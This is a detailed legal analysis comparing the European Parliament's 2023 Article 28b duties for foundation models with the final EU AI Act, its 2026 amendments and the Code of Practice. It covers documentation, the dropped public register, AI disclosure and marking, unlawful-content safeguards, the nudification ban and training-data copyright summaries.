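The confidentiality rules that keep the energy estimate from the public also cover almost everything else a provider must document about its model. Officials can request the full file, and companies that build on the model get a shorter one. By contrast, Parliament's Article 28b would have required an entry for every foundation model in a public, searchable EU database, covering its data sources, its test results and the risks its provider had been unable to remove.

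Parliament also wanted providers to run a quality management system and keep their technical documentation for ten years. The final Act sets out documentation requirements more precisely than Parliament's text did. But it doesn't require a quality management system or a public register entry for these models, and its ten-year rule applies only to the EU representatives of foreign providers.

### Documentation for companies downstream

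Paragraph 2(e) required "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use" so that downstream providers could meet their duties under Articles 16 and 28(1). Article 16 lists what the maker of a high-risk system must do, and Article 28(1) sets out when another company takes on those duties. The company with the exam-marking tool could therefore have insisted on learning enough about the model to meet them. The travel company with the booking assistant had no high-risk duties, so a provider could have argued that the instructions didn't need to help it.

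Parliament did not define the "extensive" documentation it required from foundation model providers. For high-risk systems, the draft Act already had an annex listing what the documentation must contain, and Parliament lengthened it in the same vote. Makers of those systems would have had to describe the system's main optimisation goals, its expected output quality, and examples of situations in which it should not be used. A company choosing a language model would want to know the same things, but Parliament wrote no such annex for foundation models. It also required providers to "draw up" the documents but not to hand them over, except under Article 28 when somebody integrated a model directly into a high-risk system.

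The final Act is better drafted on all of these points. Article 53(1) divides the work into two files:

- **Point (a)** covers the technical documentation, which a provider must give to the AI Office and national authorities if they ask. Annex XI sets its minimum contents: the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, its design choices and training methods, its data, its computing power and training time, and the energy figure. Providers in the upper tier must add a detailed account of their evaluations and adversarial testing.
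- **Point (b)** covers information for companies that intend to build on the model. Annex XII repeats most of the general description and adds practical details, such as the maximum size of an input and the tools a company needs to integrate the model.

Providers must keep both files up to date and make the second available to downstream companies, whether or not their products are high-risk, so the travel company is now entitled to it. The file must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The duty also covers companies that only "intend" to integrate a model, so a buyer can ask for the file before choosing a supplier.

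The downstream file has one serious gap, because Annex XII doesn't mention test results. The company with the exam-marking tool can argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without them, but the provider can reply that Article 53 protects its trade secrets. If they can't agree, the company can complain to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaint channel that the Commission opened for downstream companies whose suppliers fall short on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity.

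Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice take on more specific commitments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a single form that covers both annexes. Signatories also promise to answer a downstream company's request within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the Code encourages them to publish some of the information but doesn't require it.

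### Quality management

A quality management system is a company's written procedures for doing its work properly, including who checks what and what happens when a check fails. For high-risk AI systems, Article 17 of the draft Act listed what the procedures had to cover, such as how the company collects and filters data, which technical standards it applies and how it deals with authorities.

Paragraph 2(f), which had no such list, required the provider of a foundation model to set up a system to ensure and document its compliance with Article 28b, "with the possibility to experiment in fulfilling this requirement". Parliament didn't explain why it allowed experimentation, but it was probably because nobody had yet worked out what good procedures for training a language model looked like.

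Parliament let foundation model providers experiment but set no clear minimum. For high-risk systems, it let companies scale their procedures to their size but added that they must "in any event respect the degree of rigour" that compliance required. It wrote no such condition for foundation models. An authority might have accepted a checklist shared among the five people at the university spin-off as an experiment, or might have called it a breach.

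The duty to run a quality management system would still have been useful to supervisors. A working system leaves dated records of who checked the data and who approved the release, whereas a company can write its documentation in the week an authority asks for it. The duty would also have helped authorities enforce the vaguer points of Article 28b. Even if an authority could not say what level of predictability was "appropriate", it could have asked how the company had decided on one.

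The duty was missing from the Council Presidency's draft of 28 November 2023, and it did not return. Article 17 of the final Act applies only to high-risk systems. The closest equivalent for models is Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter, which only providers in the upper tier sign up to. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these providers must allocate four responsibilities. Roughly, the board oversees risk, particular managers own particular risks, a separate team supports and monitors those managers, and auditors provide assurance by checking the result. Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

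The Commission published that report, which includes a detailed checklist, more than a year after the Code because it thought the rule on allocating responsibilities most needed clarifying. So even the largest developers needed help with a much narrower duty than Parliament's. Commitment 8 covers only systemic risks, while a quality system under Article 28b would also have covered data governance, energy and documentation.

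### Ten years of records

Under paragraph 3, a provider had to keep its technical documentation "at the disposal of the national competent authorities" for ten years after the model's release. The April draft cited "paragraph 1(c)" here, although paragraph 1 had no points, and the June text corrected this to "paragraph 2(e)". The June text did not correct a similar error in the annex on registration, which still cites "Article 28b (e)" although the registration duty had become point (g).

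The ten-year period for keeping documentation ran from a model's release, not its withdrawal. That is plenty for a model retired after two years, but open models can stay in use much longer, and a complaint about a product may come late in its life. The rule also didn't mention quality system records, which the final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep for ten years along with the technical documentation (ai-act-law.eu).

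Article 54 keeps the ten-year rule for general-purpose models. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that deals with the authorities on its behalf. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists and keep a copy for ten years after the model's release. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. Open-source models outside the upper tier are exempt.

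If the mid-sized company from the earlier example is in Toronto, its representative has to keep the file for ten years, but the Act sets no period if the company is in Lyon. Article 53 requires the company to have current documentation ready for the authorities and has no rule for old versions. That matters because the exam-marking tool may still run on a version of the model that the provider replaced two years ago.

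The Code fills this gap for signatories. Under Measure 1.1 of its transparency chapter (English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu), they update their documentation when a model changes and keep previous versions until ten years after the model's release. Signatories to the safety and security chapter also keep detailed risk management records for at least ten years, according to the same site's overview of the Code. A European company that hasn't signed can keep less documentation.

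### The public register

The Commission had proposed a public database for high-risk AI systems in 2021, and under paragraph 2(g) foundation models would have gone into it too. Section C of Annex VIII listed what each entry had to contain. Apart from contact details, a provider would have described:

- the data sources it had used to develop the model
- the model's capabilities and limitations
- the reasonably foreseeable risks, what the provider had done about them, and any risks it had not mitigated, with an explanation of why it could not
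- the computing power and training time, and other information about the model's size and power
- its performance, including on public or industry benchmarks
- the results of internal and external testing
- the member states in which the provider had released the model

The provider had to keep the entry up to date. Section C hardly changed between April and June, so the party groups either agreed on it or did not think it worth disputing.

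Parliament would also have required the database entry for each high-risk system to give the trade name of its foundation model, an addition that attracted less notice. A parent who thought the exam-marking tool had treated their child unfairly could have looked up the tool, found the model's name, and read in the model's entry whether its developer had admitted to a problem with essays by second-language writers. They would not have needed a lawyer or a contract with either company.

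That was the best argument for the register, because the people a model affects are usually not its customers. Companies could also have used the register to compare suppliers under the same headings before speaking to a salesperson.

The register would also have shown the authorities which companies they were supervising. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, an overview for companies, lists notification only among the duties for models with systemic risk. The mid-sized company can therefore release a model in the EU without telling any authority. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly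 companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. The register would have required these companies to identify themselves.

#### Objections to the register

The most obvious objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Competitors could have used the computing power, training time and size of a model to estimate what it cost and how efficiently its developer worked. A list of data sources would have shown competitors what to collect and rights holders whom to sue. Parliament protected trade secrets in Article 28's rules on the information suppliers give their customers, but not in Article 28b or Section C.

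Publishing the remaining risks could also have helped people misuse a model. A frank entry might have revealed that a model still gave useful answers about nerve agents when asked in a certain way. The Commission had foreseen this kind of problem for high-risk systems and kept the instructions for police and border control systems out of the database, but Section C had no such exception. Providers would probably have written vague entries, which would have been safe but not very informative.

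The duties also overlapped, since a provider would have had to describe its model's limitations in the technical documentation, the instructions and the database. Developers who share models on open repositories often already publish much of this information in a model card. Volunteers who upload a model and then move on are also unlikely to keep its database entry up to date. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* objected to Article 28b as a whole partly because it treated models on open repositories the same as models deployed at scale.

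The negotiators had good reasons to shorten Section C but much weaker ones to remove it. The duplication argument is the weakest, because Annexes XI and XII of the final Act also overlap heavily. A provider with 15,000 business customers might even save work by publishing one description instead of answering requests. The objections about secrecy and misuse are stronger, but they concern only a few entries. Parliament could have asked for computing power in broad ranges and let providers report dangerous weaknesses to the authorities alone. Neither objection applies to the model's name, its capabilities, its benchmark scores or the countries where it is on sale.

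### Who can read what now

The adopted Act dropped foundation models from the database. The heading of Springlex's *Annex VIII* (2024), a copy of the final annex, refers only to the registration of high-risk systems. The entry for those systems doesn't name the underlying model either, so the parent in the example could find the tool but not learn which model it uses.

Most of the information Parliament required remains in Annexes XI and XII, but fewer people can see it. The table shows what happened to each item for a model that is not open-source.

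| Section C (public) | Annex XI (authorities) | Annex XII (downstream companies) | Who can read it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, its representative and the model's name | Not listed | Not listed | Everyone, in the training-content summary |
| Data sources | Type, origin, selection and cleaning | Type, origin and curation | Authorities and downstream companies; the public in outline |
| Capabilities and limitations | Intended tasks and evaluation results | Intended tasks; Article 53 requires "a good understanding" | Authorities and downstream companies |
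| Foreseeable risks and steps to reduce them | Upper tier, as part of testing | Not listed | AI Office, mainly for the upper tier |
| Unmitigated risks and the reasons | Not listed | Not listed | AI Office, if the provider follows the Code |
| Computing power and training time | Both | Neither | Authorities |
| Size of the model | Number of parameters | Number of parameters | Authorities and downstream companies |
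| Benchmark performance | Evaluation results | Not listed | Authorities, unless the provider publishes it |
| Internal and external test results | Evaluation results; more detail for the upper tier | Not listed | Authorities, unless the provider publishes them |
| Member states of release | Release date and distribution methods only | Release date and distribution methods only | Nobody by right |
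| Web link for more information (optional) | Not listed | Not listed | Not applicable |

The provider only has to share the documentation if the authorities ask for it. If they do, the Commission can fine the provider for an incorrect or misleading answer, so the documentation has legal force even though it isn't public.

The biggest loss is in the entries on risk. Under Section C, all three invented companies would have had to tell the public which risks they had failed to mitigate and why. Today only the frontier developer has to explain anything similar, in a report to the AI Office, and the clearest rules for that report are in the voluntary Code. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to reduce risks, and are exempt for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one.

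The university spin-off, by contrast, is exempt from both annexes under the open-source exception, but only because it has published the model itself. The public may therefore be able to find out more about the spin-off's model than about the frontier developer's, though not necessarily about its risks.

### The list of models with systemic risk

One public list in the final Act could partly replace the register. Providers notify the Commission, not the public, when a model reaches the upper tier. But Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published, and to keep it up to date.

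Even a complete list would give the public much less information than Section C. Article 52 requires only a list, without any description of the models, and lets the Commission withhold information to protect intellectual property and trade secrets. The list would also leave out every provider in the lower tier, including the mid-sized company and the spin-off.

The Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to do so began to apply. Its *Article 52* page reproduces the duty but links to no list. The Commission very likely has models to list, because it confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, and only providers of models with systemic risk have to report incidents. It may be waiting to settle arguments over classification or confidentiality, but it has not publicly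 given a reason.

Officials have been guarded about related questions too. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the first requests for information in August without naming the companies, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. There may be good reasons to keep quiet about an inquiry, but the Commission's silence on 11 September is harder to justify. It had just warned that it could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, yet it would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, as Cornelißen notes, citing heise. Under Section C, each entry would have had to name the member states where the provider had released the model.

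## What did Parliament require on AI disclosure and unlawful content, and what remains?

Paragraph 4 of Article 28b added three duties for providers of generative AI. Point (a) required them to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI, and point (b) required them to train their models with safeguards against output that breaks EU law.

The AI disclosure duty is now in Article 50 of the final Act, alongside a newer rule on marking synthetic content. Both rules apply to companies that offer AI systems, whether or not they made the model. The negotiators dropped the duty to have safeguards against unlawful content. Since 2 December 2026, however, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, so a company that offers an image generator now needs safeguards much like the ones Parliament wanted.

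### Who had the extra duties

Paragraph 4 covered providers whose foundation models were used in generative AI systems, so whether a provider had the extra duties depended partly on what others did with its model. If a stranger had built a chatbot on the university spin-off's free model, the spin-off would apparently have been required to include safeguards in training that had already finished. Any developer of a language model could have foreseen this, so the sensible course would have been to comply from the start.

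Paragraph 4 also covered companies that specialised another company's model into a generative system. The travel company with the booking assistant would therefore have had to provide the safeguards in point (b), even though another company had done most of the model's training. The company with the exam-marking tool might have been exempt if the tool returned only a mark, but a tool that also wrote comments for the pupil probably generated "complex text".

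### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Point (a) was a cross-reference to Article 52(1), the draft Act's rule that people should know when they are interacting with an AI system. That rule already bound the system's provider, so point (a) would have added almost nothing for the frontier developer, which runs its own chatbot. The mid-sized company sells access to its model and has no direct contact with the people who use its customers' products. It could have trained the model to answer honestly when asked whether it is a person, but only the customer can put a notice on the screen.

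Article 50(1) of the final Act keeps nearly all of Parliament's disclosure requirement and leaves the duty with the provider of the system. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers for companies, explains that the rule covers systems built for a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI itself communicates with a person. The notice must appear at the start of the first interaction. A provider can omit it if the AI would be obvious to an average person who is "reasonably well-informed, circumspect, and observant", but the Commission wants companies to read that exception narrowly. The travel company therefore has to provide a notice, and its model supplier doesn't.

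### Marking synthetic content

Article 28b did not require providers to mark a model's output. That requirement appeared during the trilogues, in the draft of 28 November 2023 that the Presidency attached to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model that generated audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carried a machine-readable mark and that others could detect it as artificial. The marks would have had to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

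Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* replaced that duty with a note in square brackets that the watermarking provision had moved to Article 52. It also removed marking from the list of subjects for the code of practice on models. In the final Act, the rule is Article 50(2), which binds providers of AI systems.

There are good reasons for this, since much of the marking happens in the software around a model, which attaches metadata to an image file or adjusts the choice of words to leave a statistical pattern in a text. A developer that publishes its model can't make strangers run that software. But the change brings back the problem that led Parliament to write Article 28b. The travel company must now mark its assistant's replies, though the supplier that runs the model on its own servers is much better placed to put a pattern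 into the text. Article 50(2) gives the travel company no right to the supplier's help. The Commission planned to consider, in its code on marking, techniques that model providers could use to make compliance easier for their customers.

According to the European Commission, providers don't have to mark source code, very short strings of text, or output that passes only between machines. Assistive tools for standard editing are also exempt, and there is a narrow exemption for some business and industrial uses.

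Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, meaning organisations and professionals who use an AI system, to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or has editorial control over it, but a spelling check doesn't count as review. Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because readers would need a tool to find it. Someone who posts a deepfake purely as a private person has no duty under the Act.

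#### What changed in 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending regulation, made one concession. Its new Article 111(4) gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. The extension covered only marking, so if the travel company launched its assistant in 2025, it had to notify users by August 2026 and mark output by December. A company that launched in September 2026 had to do both from the first day.

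The European Commission announced its voluntary code on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the rules began to apply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Its guidelines followed on 20 July (*Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). This timing makes the grace period easier to justify, at least for companies that had waited to see which marking techniques the Commission would accept.

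The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, and the Commission tells signatories that they can rely on it for legal certainty. But recital 41 of the amending regulation gives such codes "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity, so a signatory whose marks don't work could still be in breach. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions.

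National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The AI Office enforces it when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees the frontier developer's chatbot, while a national authority oversees the travel company's assistant. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover.

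### The safeguard against unlawful content

Point (b), the more ambitious duty, required the provider to train the model, "and where applicable, design and develop" it, so as to ensure "adequate safeguards against the generation of content in breach of Union law". The safeguards had to follow the generally acknowledged state of the art, without prejudice to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. The law firm Freshfields called the duty "somewhat ambiguous".

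The word "adequate" was the smaller source of ambiguity. A lawyer would probably have read it as requiring a provider to do about as much as careful competitors did, not to guarantee that its model would never produce anything unlawful. In 2023 that would have meant filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and testing how reliably it refused. Nobody could have said what failure rate was acceptable, and Parliament did not name a body to decide this for generative models in particular.

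#### Which laws?

The scope of "in breach of Union law" in point (b) is unclear. EU law defines some unlawful material directly, but much of it is covered by directives, which require member states to pass their own laws. Someone who spreads racist incitement or sexual images of children, for example, commits an offence under the French or Polish law that implements an EU measure. Defamation is almost entirely a matter of national law. Point (b), read strictly, would have missed much of what most people mean by illegal content. A looser reading would include anything that national laws forbid because the EU required them to, as well as breaches of the rules on copyright, data protection, consumer protection and market manipulation.

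The Digital Services Act avoids this difficulty by defining illegal content as content that breaks either EU law or the law of a member state. Parliament could have copied this definition but did not. It may have wanted to spare providers from complying with 27 sets of speech laws, which would be a reasonable motive, but members did not give that reason.

For many kinds of content, legality also depends on facts that a model doesn't have. A nude picture of a real woman may be lawful if she agreed to it and a serious wrong if she didn't, even though the image is identical. A threatening letter may be part of a novel or something the user is about to deliver to a neighbour.

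#### Over-blocking

A provider that can't distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones will tend to refuse both. An authority could have proved that safeguards were inadequate by producing a single unlawful output with a few simple prompts, whereas wrongly refused requests leave little evidence, and the users mostly try something else. The clause on freedom of expression required providers to avoid wrongful refusals but didn't specify how.

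*Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, posted on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog in May 2023 before the committee vote, asked lawmakers to learn from earlier arguments over filtering copyrighted material on platforms. It also asked them to make clear that providers' safeguards must protect "transformative uses" such as parody. Filters that compare an upload with a stored song can't recognise parody, and a model trained to avoid resembling protected works would have the same weakness. The June text did not add the clarification.

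#### The comparison with platforms

Online platforms have lighter duties for the content they carry. Under the Digital Services Act, a social network is generally not liable for an unlawful post until it knows about it, and it has no general duty to monitor what users write. Anyone can notify it of a specific item, and it must then decide about that item. Point (b) would have required a model's provider to act before release, against outputs that did not yet exist.

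The difference is defensible because a model composes the text or image itself, and its maker chose the training data, while a platform passes on what its users have written. But a model shows its output to one user, who may delete it, and a platform shows a post to thousands of people. The nearest equivalent to point (b) is the rule that the very largest platforms must assess the risk that their services spread illegal content and take reasonable steps to reduce it. That duty also depends on effort and the state of the art, and companies have been able to operate under it.

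#### The case for it

The best argument for point (b) is that some safeguards work well only if the developer builds them into the model. A company that buys access to a model can filter its answers, but it can't remove abusive images from the training data. If the developer publishes the model for download, filters on the developer's own servers no longer apply, and the only protection that comes with the download is whatever the developer added during training. A skilled user can train that protection away, but many people who misuse image tools are not skilled.

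Some material, most clearly sexual images of children, is also unlawful in nearly every context, so there is little risk of misjudging a user's purpose. If Parliament had limited point (b) to a short list of such material, most of the objections above would have been much weaker.

### How the general safeguard disappeared

The draft of 28 November 2023 included nothing from point (b) in the duties of either tier. The subject survived only in a recital on systemic risk, which in the December draft listed "the dissemination of illegal, false, discriminatory, or otherwise harmful content" as an example and in the final Act (recital 110) still mentions illegal content. Only upper-tier providers have to reduce that risk, and only where it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

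In a draft recital circulated in a document of the Council of the European Union (2023), the negotiators also wrote that the duty to label AI content should not influence a platform's decision on whether a particular item is illegal. A deepfake can therefore be unlawful even if it is labelled, or lawful except for the missing label.

The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap for AI inside very large platforms. The 2026 amending regulation makes the platform's own risk assessment under that Act the first place to examine a chatbot built into the platform. Some AI products therefore do fall under a general duty to reduce illegal output, because of where people use them.

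### The 2026 ban

The EU returned to the subject in the amending regulation, which added two prohibitions to Article 5. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who was Parliament's rapporteur for the amendments, led the push for the ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of somebody into a fake nude, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

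Selling a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material is illegal. A provider also may not put an ordinary image generator on the market if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

| | Point (b), June 2023 | Article 5, since December 2026 |
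|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers of foundation models used in generative AI, and firms that specialise them | Providers of AI systems, and deployers who use one to make the material |
| Content | Anything in breach of EU law | Realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent; child sexual abuse material |
| Safeguards | "Adequate", following the state of the art | "Reasonable and adequate", allowing for foreseeable misuse |
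| After release | Nothing specific | Correct misuse that the provider observes or others report |
| Highest fine | EUR 10 million or 2% of turnover | EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover |

The figures for the new fine come from Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law.

The wording on safeguards closely resembles point (b), and the regulation adds detail that Parliament left out in 2023. Recital 12 suggests data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and output, abuse detection, and a complaints channel. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Companies will no doubt cite this wording, which is a little softer than "reliably prevent" in the article.

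The drafters also addressed over-blocking, mostly by narrowing what the rules cover. The rule on intimate material excludes cartoonish images, people nobody could identify, and medical uses such as mammograms. It also allows editing the background of an existing intimate picture. A company that offers a tool for making intimate images must have a way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown, because the image alone can't show whether that person consented. Testers who check a system's safeguards by trying to make it produce child abuse material can rely on a defence where national law provides one. Point (b) would have required developers to test for the same material but had no such clause.

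The ban revives point (b) for only a small part of its original range, though the case for it was strongest there. It does not cover incitement, fraud or invented accusations against real people. It binds the provider of the system, so a company that builds an image app on somebody else's model is responsible, even though it can't do the data cleaning or much of the refusal training on the recital's list. Filters on its own app may be enough. It is less clear whether a developer that publishes only an image model's parameters has put an "AI system" on the market. The Act generally distinguishes models from systems, but recital 12 mentions open-source releases in its discussion of which corrections are reasonable.

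The rule on use leaves a gap as well. Deployers do not include people acting privately, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate isn't breaking the AI Act, though he may well be committing a crime under national law. Action against the apps therefore matters more than action against their users. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement, and the Commission is still working out its interpretation. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

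## What did Parliament require on copyrighted training data, and what remains?

Paragraph 4(c) required providers of generative AI to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The final Act keeps the summary and extends it to all training content, copyrighted or not. It also requires every provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law, which Article 28b did not. But the Commission's template for the summary requires so little detail that most authors can't tell from a summary whether a company trained on their work. The largest developers have mostly published less than the template requires.

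### From disclosure to a summary

The draft of 14 April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, required providers to "document and disclose the use of training data protected under copyright law". It did not specify to whom, or in how much detail, so a company could have read it as a duty only to acknowledge using copyrighted data, which was already widely known, while a songwriter could have expected the company to name every song.

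The version that Wolters Kluwer's blog quoted in May required a public summary but set no standard for it. The June text, which Freshfields quotes in full, required "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Parliament made this duty "without prejudice" to copyright legislation, so publishing a summary would not have excused an infringement.

Parliament did not state in the paragraph what the summary had to be detailed enough for, and it provided no template. A summary with enough detail for a journalist may therefore be useless to a novelist who wants to sue.

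### The right to opt out

Under EU law, authors control the copying of their work, including temporary copies. A company that trains a model has to download and store texts and images, so without an exception it would need permission for nearly all of them.

Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, the EU's 2019 copyright directive, contains such an exception for "text and data mining", defined as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone, including a commercial company, may copy works for this purpose on two main conditions: they must have lawful access to the works, and the right holders must not have reserved their rights. Under Article 4(3), right holders can reserve their rights in any appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice on a website. A company then needs permission to mine the work. A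 separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out. The university could use it for research, but its spin-off company probably could not.

This makes transparency important. A newspaper that puts an opt-out notice on its site can see in its server logs which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) have visited. But it can't see whether an AI company got its articles from somebody else's dataset, or whether a crawler's owner used them in training, so it has little means of finding out whether companies respect its opt-out.

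Opt-out notices also work badly for material that has been copied to other sites. A photographer can put a notice on her own website, but not on other sites that have reposted her pictures.

### Could a provider know what was protected?

The main practical objection to paragraph 4(c) was that nobody has a list of copyrighted works. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, when somebody creates something original. Whether a work has copyright depends on its originality and, usually, on when its author died, and authors often sell their rights. A company with several billion web pages can't examine each one for originality and trace its owner. The article on Wolters Kluwer's blog therefore called the duty, as worded in May 2023, "impossible to comply with". Turre's *The EU jeopardises copyright system in an artificial intelligence hysteria*, from a Finnish law firm, called Parliament's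 copyright provisions "foreign to the copyright doctrine" and blamed lobbying by right holders' organisations.

The objection is right about a list of protected works but weaker against a summary of them. A provider can report that it trained on news sites, published novels and a database of song lyrics without judging each web page. It could also have summarised all its data and assumed that most of it was protected, since nearly everything people have written online is recent enough to be under copyright if it is original. But if that was the sensible way to comply, the words "protected under copyright law" made the duty harder to meet without making the summary more informative.

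Many right holders want more than a summary. In January 2026, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted 17 to 3, with 2 abstentions, to call for "a list of each copyrighted work used" and detailed records of crawling, according to the European Parliament's *Protect copyrighted work used by generative AI, say Legal Affairs MEPs*. The list has the same problem as the 2023 duty, but worse. The crawling records are much more practical, because a crawler needs the address of every page it visits and can easily save it. The provider could then publish or share the addresses, and right holders, who know what they own, could identify their works.

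### What the negotiators changed

The negotiators solved the problem of identifying copyrighted material by no longer limiting the duty to it. Article 53(1)(d) of the final Act requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", whatever its legal status. *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023), written days after the December deal, called this "a clear improvement" because providers no longer seemed to have to separate protected from unprotected material.

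The change also makes the summary useful to more people. Someone who posted on a web forum can look for signs that a company used their personal data, and a company building on a model can check whether it was trained on much Estonian text.

The duty in the final Act covers every general-purpose model, while Parliament's covered only generative AI. In practice this adds few models, since nearly all general-purpose models generate text, images or sound. Open-source providers must also publish the summary, as they would have had to under Article 28b.

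#### The copyright policy

Article 53(1)(c), which had no equivalent in Article 28b, requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights, and in particular for identifying and complying with opt-outs. Related rights belong to performers, record producers and press publishers, among others.

The negotiators tightened this wording after 6 December 2023. That day's draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, required providers to "respect" opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technologies "where applicable". The text in force, as published by the European Commission, replaces "respect" with "comply with" and drops "where applicable". The Act's requirement is still to have a policy, and the courts decide whether a provider has infringed copyright.

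The drafters also dealt with companies that train models outside Europe. Copyright law is territorial, so a company that copies books in Texas is normally subject to American law. Under what became recital 106, any provider that places a model on the EU market should respect EU opt-outs, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. Otherwise a company could gain an advantage over its European rivals by training under weaker rules.

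Extending the duty to training outside the EU could be the most important addition, since many of the largest developers train in the United States. But its legal basis is weak because it appears only in a recital. Article 53 itself requires a policy to comply with "Union law", which copying in Texas arguably doesn't break. The best argument for the extension is that the article expressly mentions opt-outs under Article 4(3) and regulates what a company must do to sell in the EU, not what it may copy elsewhere. No court has settled the point.

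#### Where the final duty is weaker

Parliament's negotiators proposed a recital saying that the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", naming the main datasets and describing the rest in narrative form rather than itemising them. The final version, recital 107, adds that the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, a purpose Parliament had left out in June. But it also adds that providers' trade secrets need protection, and it softens "comprehensive" to "generally comprehensive".

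Companies that adapt somebody else's model also have less to do. Under paragraph 4(c), the travel company with the booking assistant would have had to publish a summary of its use of copyrighted training data. It doesn't have to now, because its fine-tuning falls below the Commission's threshold.

### The Commission's template

Article 53 left the AI Office to decide how detailed the public summary of training data must be. The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. The template has three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the overall size and type of the data, the second lists the sources, and the third describes how the provider handled opt-outs and removed illegal content.

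The required detail varies with the source:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data used of that type (text, images and so on); a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from right holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
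| Pages the provider crawled | Crawler names, behaviour and dates; a description of the content; the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content |
| The same, for small and medium-sized companies | As above, but the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services |
| Data generated by AI | The name of the model that generated it, if that model is on the market |

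Providers must give the size of the data as one of three bands for each type. For text, the bands are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. One model in the middle band could have trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. For images, the boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours.

The 3% rule can leave unnamed the dataset that may matter most to a novelist. Suppose the university spin-off took all its 8 trillion tokens from public datasets, one of which consisted of 200,000 pirated novels. At about 130,000 tokens a novel, that dataset would hold 26 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the total. The spin-off would have to name only datasets above 240 billion tokens, so it could cover this one in a general description of its smaller datasets.

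The list of domains has gaps too. If the mid-sized company crawled 3 million domains, it would have to list 300,000 of them, while a small company that did the same would have to list only 1,000. A poet whose website holds forty short poems would probably not appear even on the longer list. A photographer who sells through a picture agency might find the agency's domain but would not learn whether the crawler had collected her photographs.

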